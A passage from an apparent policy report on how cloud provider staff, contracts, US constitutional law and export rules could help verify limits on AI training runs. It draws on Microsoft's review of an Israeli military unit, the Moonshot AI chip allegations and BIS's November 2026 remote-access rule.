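| Detailed counts of a chip's operations | Depends on the chip | A chip maker may disable the counters, since they can leak information about the data |
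| Readings from monitoring software inside the job | Only if the customer includes it | The customer controls the protected software |
| Code, training data and weights | No | Staff see only encrypted data |

Alibaba Cloud's SkeletonHunter should still work, because it needs only the amount of data passing through each network card. The second version of Aegis relies on a modified communication library that runs with the customer's job, and a customer could leave that library out.

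Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers could also use confidential computing to prove what kind of data they trained on, or that they ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Provider staff can't establish either fact today. An inspectorate with such proofs would have less need to ask staff about the contents of a training run, though it might still ask them whether the developer had declared all of its chips.

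### What the contracts allow

AWS's general customer agreement is looser than the Nitro clause. In the June 2026 version, AWS promises not to access or use content except as necessary to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. "Maintain or provide" could cover a good deal of troubleshooting on services where staff have technical access. The design of Nitro machines prevents access that the agreement might otherwise permit.

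The agreement also forbids AWS from disclosing content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. AWS will tell the customer about such an order unless that would be illegal. An employee who emailed a customer's code to an inspectorate would therefore put AWS in breach of contract, unless a law required or protected the disclosure.

This promise covers content. The agreement deals separately with account information, such as names and payment details, and the Service Terms deal with usage data. A large developer will often have negotiated a stricter contract that also makes its cluster size and delivery dates confidential. Capacity figures are blacked out in Anthropic's agreements, which suggests that the company cares about such details.

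AWS can also investigate by asking customers, who must supply information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to check that they are following the agreement. It can suspend service for serious breaches. These powers belong to the company, so a network engineer with a suspicion would have to persuade the compliance or legal team to use them. Because the powers apply to breaches of the AWS agreement, a treaty limit on training would matter only if the law or the contract incorporated it.

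Employees' confidentiality duties normally come from their employment contracts and company policies, since they aren't parties to the customer agreement. These contracts and policies tend to define confidential information broadly, so an employee may have promised to keep a chip count secret even if it doesn't qualify as customer content.

### Noticing and searching

Staff sometimes see customer data without meaning to. Microsoft gives the example of a network team that captures some customer data while recording traffic on a faulty device. Lockbox doesn't require approval for this, and Microsoft says such incidents rarely expose meaningful amounts of data. An engineer might also learn of a training run from a machine's label or a remark in a support call.

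Authorised work can reveal more. An engineer with permission to fix a slow job may need to study its settings for a week, and she will still know afterwards that it was training a very large model. Her permission covers only the repair, so she would exceed it if she stayed in the system to copy the customer's plans for its next model.

Snooping means opening records without a work reason. For example, someone who looked up a job's whole history in Alibaba Cloud's log service would have trouble explaining the search if nothing was wrong with the job. An engineer who looked because she feared a treaty breach would leave the same entry in an access log as one selling secrets to a competitor.

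A verification scheme would therefore do better to ask staff what they already know from their work than to encourage them to search. Baker and colleagues' proposed whistleblower programme fits this approach, because employees would only check statements about their own jobs. Access logs might even support a witness's account by showing that she opened a particular record on the date she remembers. But the company keeps the logs, so an inspectorate would need some way to obtain them unaltered.

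### What the US government could demand

A government could order providers to hand over information that their contracts would otherwise keep private. In the United States, the order would have to respect the Constitution. Lu argues that its legality would depend on what the government asked for.

| Demand | Lu's assessment |
|---|---|
| Customer names, payment details, computing power used and duration | Probably permissible |
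| The provider's opinion on whether a model could be misused | Doubtful, because it may compel speech |
| Customers' encrypted content | May be an unconstitutional search |
| A new tool for decrypting customers' data | Probably unconstitutional compelled speech |

Lu bases these predictions on cases about phones, email and files stored in the cloud. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not by a private company acting for its own reasons. A company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent, and then the amendment applies. Appeals courts use several tests to decide whether a company has become an agent.

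Lu's closest comparison is with the federal law on images of child sexual abuse, which requires online platforms to report images they know about but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have held that platforms that search voluntarily aren't government agents. A draft rule that the US Commerce Department issued in 2024 would similarly have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs that they knew about. An order to inspect training data would be different. Providers don't publicly claim to inspect it now, so they would struggle to show that they had their own reasons for doing so.

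The same cases bear on workload classifiers. Two appeals courts have ruled that when software flags a file and no employee opens it, officials who open it without a warrant go further than the company did. Two others have allowed officials to open such files without a warrant. Officials might therefore need a warrant in some parts of the country to examine the data behind a classifier's flag on a training run.

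Even against government searches, the Fourth Amendment protects only information that someone can reasonably expect to keep private. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Lu argues that compute metrics are similar, because providers use them for routine business. She compares encrypted content to the contents of a locked container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has objected that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which doesn't create a right to privacy. Lu cites other commentators who reply that people can learn a language but generally can't guess an encryption key.

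Lu wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which police had obtained phone location records from Google. The justices ruled 6–3 that this was a search, even though Google held the records and the police got only about two hours of them. The majority compared the records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" on a company's servers. That comparison strengthens Lu's argument about content. The ruling also suggests that even a brief look at protected data would count as a search.

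*Chatrie* weakens her reasoning about metrics, though probably not her conclusion. Phone companies also keep location records for routine business, and the Supreme Court had already protected those records in 2018, so a business purpose doesn't by itself remove protection. The court relied on how much the records reveal about a person's life and how hard it is to avoid creating them. A bill for chips may reveal a company's research plans, but it doesn't show whom people visit, and the company chose to rent the chips.

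Justice Alito warned in his dissent that the majority's logic could extend to records of a person's Amazon purchases, which resemble a cloud bill. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) treats this as possible and notes that *Smith* and *Miller* are still good law. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* adds that a user's general consent to a cloud service may not remove protection from the resulting data. That would help customers whose providers rely on broad terms of service.

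Detailed telemetry is harder to classify than a bill because it can reveal how a customer has divided its model. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house. A developer could argue that power and traffic readings reveal its private work in the same way. But *Kyllo* depended mainly on the special protection of homes, and a provider takes these readings with its own equipment to keep its machines running.

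With a warrant based on probable cause, officials could lawfully demand one customer's content, but routine inspection of every large customer would be much harder to justify. If the customer used confidential computing and held its own keys, the provider might have nothing readable to hand over.

The rule about government agents could also affect individual employees. The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't apply if a network engineer volunteers what she noticed at work, but a court might treat her as the government's agent if an official asks her to open a customer's files. A US scheme that relied on provider staff would therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason not to ask them to search.

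### Reports and decryption tools as speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, which can include reports from companies. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Lu thinks a record of when a training run took place and how much computing it used would qualify, but a judgement about whether the model could help criminals might not.

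Fact and judgement are harder to separate than this suggests. A provider can establish from its records that a customer had 38,200 chips for 90 days, but it may have to infer from power readings that the customer trained a model, and a classifier can get that inference wrong. A careful rule would require providers to report the measurements and leave their interpretation to the government.

Lu's argument against forcing providers to build decryption tools is more speculative. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and she argues that a provider's encryption expresses its commitment to privacy, so an order to build a way around it would force the provider to contradict itself. The question came up in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before a court could settle the question.

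Other scholars reply that code that only performs a function isn't protected speech. This objection seems strong, because otherwise a company could turn almost any engineering requirement into a free-speech dispute by publicly opposing it. Lu is more convincing on how broad such an order would be. A decryption tool for all cloud customers would expose huge amounts of data to find a few training runs, and developers could defeat it by adding their own encryption.

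Lu recommends limiting reports to objective metrics, and she accepts that this would make them less useful.

### European data protection law

EU privacy law would probably be less of an obstacle to reporting a company's use of computing because, as Heim and colleagues point out, EU data protection law protects individuals more than companies. A record that a company used 20,000 chips for three months isn't personal data in itself, although the name and email address of the engineer who ordered the chips are. Training data can contain information about millions of people, so a provider that opened it to check on a customer would face much stricter rules than one that reported the chip count.

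## Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

In 2025, Microsoft investigated how an Israeli military unit was using its Azure cloud, and it disabled some of the unit's services without opening any of its files. The dispute concerned stored phone calls and AI services, not a frontier training run, but it is the best-documented case of a hyperscaler using its own business records to investigate a customer.

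### A review that found no breach

In early 2025, the Associated Press described Microsoft's close partnership with Israel's Ministry of Defense, according to Fortune. Microsoft workers had already founded No Azure for Apartheid in 2024, which campaigns against the company's contracts with Israel, according to The National (2026).

Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review on May 15, 2025. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service.

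Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on clouds that other companies provided. A provider investigating an AI developer would likewise be unable to see what the developer did on chips it owned or rented from other companies.

The review also depended on employees telling investigators what they knew. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that the review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". Later events make this plausible. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that a team from headquarters had gone to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the ministry. It was investigating a claim that local managers hadn't been fully open about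 how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, didn't name its sources, and Microsoft declined to respond.

### What the journalists found

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. The evidence came from 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and a cache of leaked Microsoft documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

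The documents suggested that Microsoft was holding 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists equated this to about 200 million hours of audio. That works out at 57.5 megabytes an hour, which is reasonable for sound files, but the comparison assumes that all the data was audio. A storage total, like a bill for chip-hours, shows how much a customer used but not the purpose. The journalists also couldn't tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units were buying cloud services from Microsoft.

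The leaked documents showed that Unit 8200 intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. By early 2022, engineers from Microsoft and the unit were designing a separate area of the cloud for the unit, and according to one document, they were in contact every day. Some of the Microsoft engineers had served in Unit 8200.

Even so, the documents don't appear to state the project's ultimate goal. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The unit had told Microsoft that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio. An employee could have guessed the purpose from that without opening any recordings.

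Microsoft replied that it hadn't known about any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, what kind of data the unit intended to store. Microsoft's account and the intelligence source's could both be true, since local executives may have understood the project without telling headquarters.

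The Israeli military first responded that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That claim is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May, which listed Azure cloud services among the products the company supplied to the defence ministry.

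### Investigating without reading content

Microsoft opened a second review on August 15, 2025, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft was now investigating a specific allegation, after a first review that looked broadly at whether its technology had harmed people in Gaza. If the allegation was true, the unit had broken Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

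On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a memo titled *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. Investigators had used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

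These findings are narrower than the original allegation. Microsoft hasn't published the messages it relied on, and Smith didn't say in his memo that the company had confirmed mass surveillance. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that Covington had finished its work and that its factual findings hadn't changed. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The company could therefore suspend the services without first proving what the files contained.

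The investigators never opened the customer's content. Smith explained that respecting customers' privacy means not accessing their content "in this type of investigation". Microsoft's Customer Lockbox procedure normally requires customer approval for such access, but it has an exception for abuse investigations, so the requirement wouldn't necessarily have stopped the investigators.

Smith thanked the Guardian and wrote that some of its sources outside Microsoft had information the company couldn't access because of those commitments. These sources presumably included the Israeli intelligence officers. Because some of the most useful witnesses worked for the customer, the case is weaker evidence for relying on provider staff than it may seem.

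### Engineers, sources and protesters

The engineers who worked with Unit 8200 were probably best placed to understand the project, but they may have had the most reason to keep quiet. Some had personal ties to the unit, and others may have needed security clearances. In its final summary, Microsoft promises to look more closely at how it manages clearances in certain countries and to give employees clearer guidance. It doesn't say that a clearance prevented anyone from speaking to investigators, though that would be one explanation for the first review's failure.

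Other employees protested publicly. In May 2025, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual developer conference. In late August, protesters occupied Smith's office in Redmond, Washington, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Globes reports that Microsoft fired two of the employees involved. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reports that a dozen employees in total were fired or arrested after protests.

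+972 Magazine didn't name its Microsoft sources, which gave them some protection that the protesters lacked. But leaked documents can help an employer identify a source.

The effects of the protests are hard to separate from those of the leaks. Protesters were already pressing Microsoft before its first review, which found no breach. The company opened its second review nine days after the Guardian's article, and said the reporting had raised "additional and precise allegations". The protests may have made Microsoft more willing to respond, but the journalists gave it specific claims to check.

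Managers also faced consequences. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026, and Globes reports that several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left. Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary. In its announcement, Microsoft praised Haimovich's record and described him as stepping down. No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of trying to hide its actions.

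Microsoft has since given employees another way to report concerns about how it develops or supplies technology, called Trusted Technology Review. Employees can report anonymously, and the company's confidentiality and non-retaliation policies apply. An engineer could use it to report a suspicious training run, but Microsoft would decide what to do with the report. Whether the law would protect her if she went to an outside body is a separate question.

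Some employees still went public or spoke to outsiders. A Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to act, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026). On December 7, 2026, two advocacy groups filed a complaint with the Dutch data protection authority, using evidence from a Microsoft whistleblower. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reports that the evidence included internal documents linking data at a Microsoft site in the Netherlands to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use.

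This complaint concerns the app, not the archive of calls. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that Amnesty International examined the whistleblower's material and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch cloud services. An inspectorate would want similar confirmation of an employee's claim about a training run. That might be harder to get, because outsiders can install and study an app but have no such access to a private cluster.

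### After Microsoft disabled the services

Microsoft's decision ended Unit 8200's access to certain services but may not have ended the surveillance. The unit had expected the move and made extra backups, according to press reports. Microsoft's final summary cites public reporting that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. By May 2026, Globes estimated that defence computing units had moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products, and both sides reportedly wanted to renew a smaller version of their contract.

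Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) published a letter in which several rights groups urged Microsoft to do more to avoid contributing to abuses. In Israel, Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that blocking the unit could harm national security, because the recordings help the army detect planned attacks. Several intelligence sources had told +972 Magazine that the system saved Israeli lives. Others said the unit had used it to plan lethal airstrikes and to find excuses for arrests.

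The decision also affected a criminal case in the United States. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* describes court filings about a man whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the October 7 attacks. A representative of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, told the FBI that the Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings of his calls since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. Investigators still had copies of some recordings, but the defence challenged the process of authenticating them. No ruling had been reported by mid-October 2026.

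A provider that suspended an AI developer could create a similar problem. The developer might lose access to logs showing what it had trained, including logs that could clear it of wrongdoing. Before shutting down a cluster, the provider would need to preserve those logs in a form that an inspectorate could later authenticate.

### Applying the method to training runs

A provider could use the same kinds of records to investigate a suspected training run. The right-hand column below is an extrapolation from the Israeli case.

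| Type of evidence | Unit 8200 case | Possible equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and financial records | Use of storage and AI services | Number of chips, hours and payments |
| Internal documents and messages | Plans to move secret data to Azure | Planned size and dates of the run |
| Engineers' conversations with the customer | The files were audio | The job was training a single model |
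| Customer content | Microsoft didn't open it | Code, training data and weights, which the provider needn't open |

The evidence in the second and third rows could fill gaps in the telemetry. Traffic between chips may be consistent with one large run or several smaller ones, but an email in which the customer asks for "enough capacity to finish the new model by June" would favour one large run. An investigator could then check the email against the delivery dates and power logs, in case the plan had changed.

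Microsoft already had its financial records and internal messages when it cleared the ministry in its first review. The second review suggests that a provider may need a precise question to make use of the records it holds. An inspectorate that asked whether any customer had broken a treaty might likewise be told that none had. It would probably learn more by asking about a named customer, a particular cluster and a three-month period, but it would need a tip or other evidence to choose them.

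Delay would be a greater problem for training runs. Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the Guardian's article and more than three years after engineers began working with Unit 8200. Project Rainier could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days. A review at Microsoft's pace could show that a developer had broken a limit, but would probably be too late to stop the run.

The comparison is also imperfect because different facts would prove a breach in each case. Staff who knew that an intelligence unit needed space for an enormous number of audio files could guess that it was collecting phone calls. Training models is an AI developer's ordinary business, so knowing that it is training one reveals nothing improper. If the rule were a limit on the number of computing operations, investigators would still need to measure the size of the run, which they couldn't do from emails about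 its purpose.

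## Runs placed abroad: Moonshot AI and the US remote access rule

Microsoft knew who its customer was, but an AI developer that rents chips in another country may do so through intermediaries, and the people who maintain the machines may never learn its name. In July 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, of using restricted US chips in Thailand. In November, the US government introduced a rule that requires data centre operators around the world to check whether their large customers belong to Chinese companies.

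### What Kratsios alleged

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking US export controls. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies.

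That article's headline goes further than Kratsios did. In the words the article quotes, he called the training likely and didn't say Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. *สหรัฐฯ กล่าวหาบริษัทจีน Moonshot AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยีจาก Anthropic* (2026), from the Thai news agency InfoQuest, also reports the training only as likely. Kratsios named Kimi K3 in a separate accusation, that Moonshot had built it partly by training on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

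Moonshot and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Almost a week later, neither had publicly addressed the chip allegation, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). A spokesman for China's foreign ministry, Lin Jian, answered on July 23 without confirming or denying that Moonshot used the chips. He credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness, and objected to turning technology and trade into political issues, the Chinese business magazine *Caijing* reported in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026).

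No provider has replied either, because Kratsios didn't name one. Stanciuc also reports that Kratsios hadn't coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. The allegation may rest on good intelligence, but the US government hasn't published evidence that would let an outsider check it. An employee at the Thai site could supply much of the missing detail, such as the number of chips and the dates, if she knew the customer was Moonshot.

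### Buying chips and renting them

Kratsios's two claims had different legal consequences in July 2026. A supplier needed a US licence to sell Moonshot a GB300 server, even for use in Thailand. BIS had required such licences for companies headquartered in China since November 2023, and its May 31, 2026 guidance confirmed that the requirement also covered their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

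If a Thai company lawfully owned the GB300s and rented them to Moonshot, the rental itself probably broke no US export rule. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network fell outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

*Caijing* lists several exceptions. A company on a US blacklist needed permission to rent controlled computing power. A customer was not allowed to hide its real owner behind a shell company and give the provider false documents, and nobody was allowed to secretly ship the chips on to China.

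A technician could replace parts in Moonshot's servers for a year without learning whether Moonshot owned or rented them, because the machines look the same either way. Staff who handle purchase contracts, leases and insurance would know, so in this case an accounts employee who has never seen the cluster might be best able to recognise a breach.

### Capacity in Southeast Asia and Europe

Moonshot was one of many Chinese companies interested in chips abroad. *Caijing* reports that Chinese developers commonly do their training, which requires the most computing power, in foreign data centres and serve the models to users from data centres in China. One person in the industry told the magazine that he had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect sites in Southeast Asia. The contracted capacity of data centres in Johor, Malaysia, grew from under 400 megawatts at the end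 of 2023 to more than 2,300, though not all of it serves Chinese customers.

A few days after Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese developers accessed Nvidia chips overseas. Stanciuc reports that they were compiling one list of countries with black markets that moved chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. Unusually, the second list covered conduct that was then legal.

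By November, Moonshot was also in talks with at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs, according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* (2026). Moonshot mainly wanted the GPUs to serve models but was also interested in capacity for training. If they matched the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, 8,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in about 170 days at 34% utilisation. The sales staff in those talks would know Moonshot's name and what it said it wanted the chips for, but not how it would use them a year later.

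On November 12, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, cited three people familiar with the matter who described a wider rush by Chinese companies to reserve capacity abroad before Washington restricted it. They said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. All three declined to be named or to identify the cloud provider. Their accounts show that people in this business will talk to a journalist, at least about plans that are still legal.

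### Who knows the real customer

Suppose a Malaysian company buys 4,000 chips and installs them in a data centre in Thailand operated by another company. It leases the chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a developer in Beijing. Each company has a contract with those it deals with directly and may know nothing about the others. The next table shows what their employees would probably know and whose law would mainly govern them.

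| Employee | What the employee probably knows | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| Finance staff of the chip owner, in Malaysia | Where the chips are, who leases them and for how long | Malaysian law |
| Technician at the data centre, in Thailand | Whether the machines are present and busy, and the reseller's name | Thai law |
| Sales staff of the reseller, in Singapore | The developer's name, the number of chips and the stated purpose | Singapore law |
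| Engineer at the developer, in Beijing | What the chips are training and which other sites it uses | Chinese law |

US export law applies to the chips wherever they are, in addition to local law, because the US claims control over their re-export and transfer abroad. US law would determine whether the chips needed a licence, but Thai law and the technician's employment contract would largely determine whether she could tell anyone about them. The companies may also have chosen another country's law for their contracts with one another.

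The technician might still guess who the real user is. Support requests might arrive in Chinese during Beijing office hours, or a group of engineers from one company might tour the building before the contract starts. But many companies in Southeast Asia have Chinese-speaking staff, and a customer can route its connections through another country. Such clues would justify asking the sales department about the customer, but they wouldn't be enough to accuse anyone.

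Sales staff know more only if the developer deals with them openly. If the developer uses a shell company, the reseller's records may list a Singapore firm with a local director and a plausible business plan. Possibly only the people who set up the shell know the real user's name.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard these connections are to trace. It has been suspected of helping Chinese customers get access to restricted Nvidia chips, and it denies illegally diverting any to China. Reuters found Singapore business filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary had provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. Staff maintaining Speedmatrix's machines would have had no reason to know about the financing. The filings don't show who used any chips, and AsiaOne doesn't report that the financing broke a rule.

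The technician may be the better witness to chip smuggling. If a buyer claims to have installed 10,000 chips in a data hall, anyone who works there can say whether the racks are empty. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors say a substantial portion went to China. None of the defendants has been convicted.

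### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its remote access rule on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect on November 19. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could revise it.

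The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if they get access indirectly, such as through a reseller. The rule doesn't ban Chinese companies from renting chips, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

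If a data centre that already has the chips begins serving such customers, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, or aggregate TPP, which US export rules use to measure computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. For the H100:

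- 989 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = a TPP of about 15,800
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

A Blackwell chip in a GB200 system has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them reach the threshold. They would fill just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

This is a low threshold by frontier standards. At 34% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS chose a level of computing power at which a company could train or run advanced models, and the rule covers both. If the clusters of 8,000 GPUs that Moonshot discussed in Europe used GB200 chips, each would be about 27 times the threshold, which would apply even if Moonshot only served models on them.

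An operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing the chips between buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would treat them as one, and suggests that the industry comment on how sites are added together.

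The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. So a Thai-owned data centre now needs a licence for new advanced chips even if it has no Chinese customers.

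BIS's legal authority to regulate remote access is uncertain. Its powers developed around the movement of goods, and Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether they extended to cloud services at all. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access directly. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate hasn't acted on it. BIS attaches the licence to the chips, so it avoids claiming that a rental is itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows but doesn't entirely reverse the agency's old position on cloud computing. The operator of a data centre that received its chips years ago could still argue in court that nobody has exported or transferred anything since.

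### What staff now have to find out

The November rule depends on simpler facts than a treaty limit on training runs, which would require someone to establish how many operations went into one model. Compliance staff have to find out who ultimately owns the customer, and sales or billing staff already know how many chips it rents. Nobody has to measure utilisation or distinguish training from serving.

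Network engineers also know whether two sites work as one. Since November, a cable between two buildings in Johor could determine whether a customer's contract for 500 H100s in each building requires a licence.

Staff must know what the chips are doing in only one common case, when a customer relies on an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s for recommendations without anyone needing a licence. If it later used them to train a language model, the exemption would presumably no longer apply. The provider's staff might notice a change in the traffic between the chips, but they would depend heavily on what the retailer told them.

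BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate each customer thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls it, even through other companies. The agency's summary of the rule doesn't mention regular reports on what customers train. Export regulations already require companies to keep records of controlled transactions, generally for five years, so a compliance officer's notes on a customer's owners should often still exist after the contract ends.

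This should give an inspectorate a written record, which the Moonshot case lacks. For a large cluster of advanced US chips, at least one person at the data centre should have asked who owns or controls the customer and written down the answer. The answer might be wrong, since an ownership check depends on the documents the customer provides. But if the customer lied, its false declaration would itself be evidence.

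### The 2024 proposal and the January 2026 rule

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to report a foreign customer's large training run when they or their resellers became aware of it (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). Each report would have covered the expected amount of computing power, the start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's security practices. Providers would also have had to verify their foreign customers and identify the "beneficial owners" who ultimately control them.

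Allison and Triolo point out that providers could fill in only part of such a report from their own records. Providers would probably have to ask the customer about training methods, safety tests and past security breaches. An employee who signed the report would know what the customer had said, but not necessarily whether it was true.

The department hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but it remains unfinished. The proposal might not have covered Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand, because it applied to US providers and their resellers. A Thai company that bought its own servers and rented them out would not have had to report anything.

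A third set of checks applies to chips that go to China itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licences for buyers in China or Macau if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, as with Nvidia's H200. A GB300 is too powerful to qualify. BIS still applies a presumption of refusal when a Chinese company wants to use the chips in a third country. Moonshot would therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Bangkok.

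The exporter has to describe how the buyer will check its own customers and give BIS a list of intended remote users in or from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Someone at the Chinese buyer therefore has to know what happens to the finished models, which provider staff normally have no reason to follow. BIS estimates that submitting an application takes about half an hour, which is unlikely to include tracing the owners of every remote user.

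| | 2024 proposal | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Unfinished | In force since January 15, 2026 | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Who has to check customers | US providers and their resellers | Buyers in China or Macau, with the exporter answering for them | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories |
| Main trigger | A foreign customer trains a large model | A licence application for H200s or weaker chips | More than 12 million aggregate TPP for companies from listed countries |
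| Information about training | Size, dates and details of each run | Who may receive models trained on the chips | No regular report in BIS's summary |

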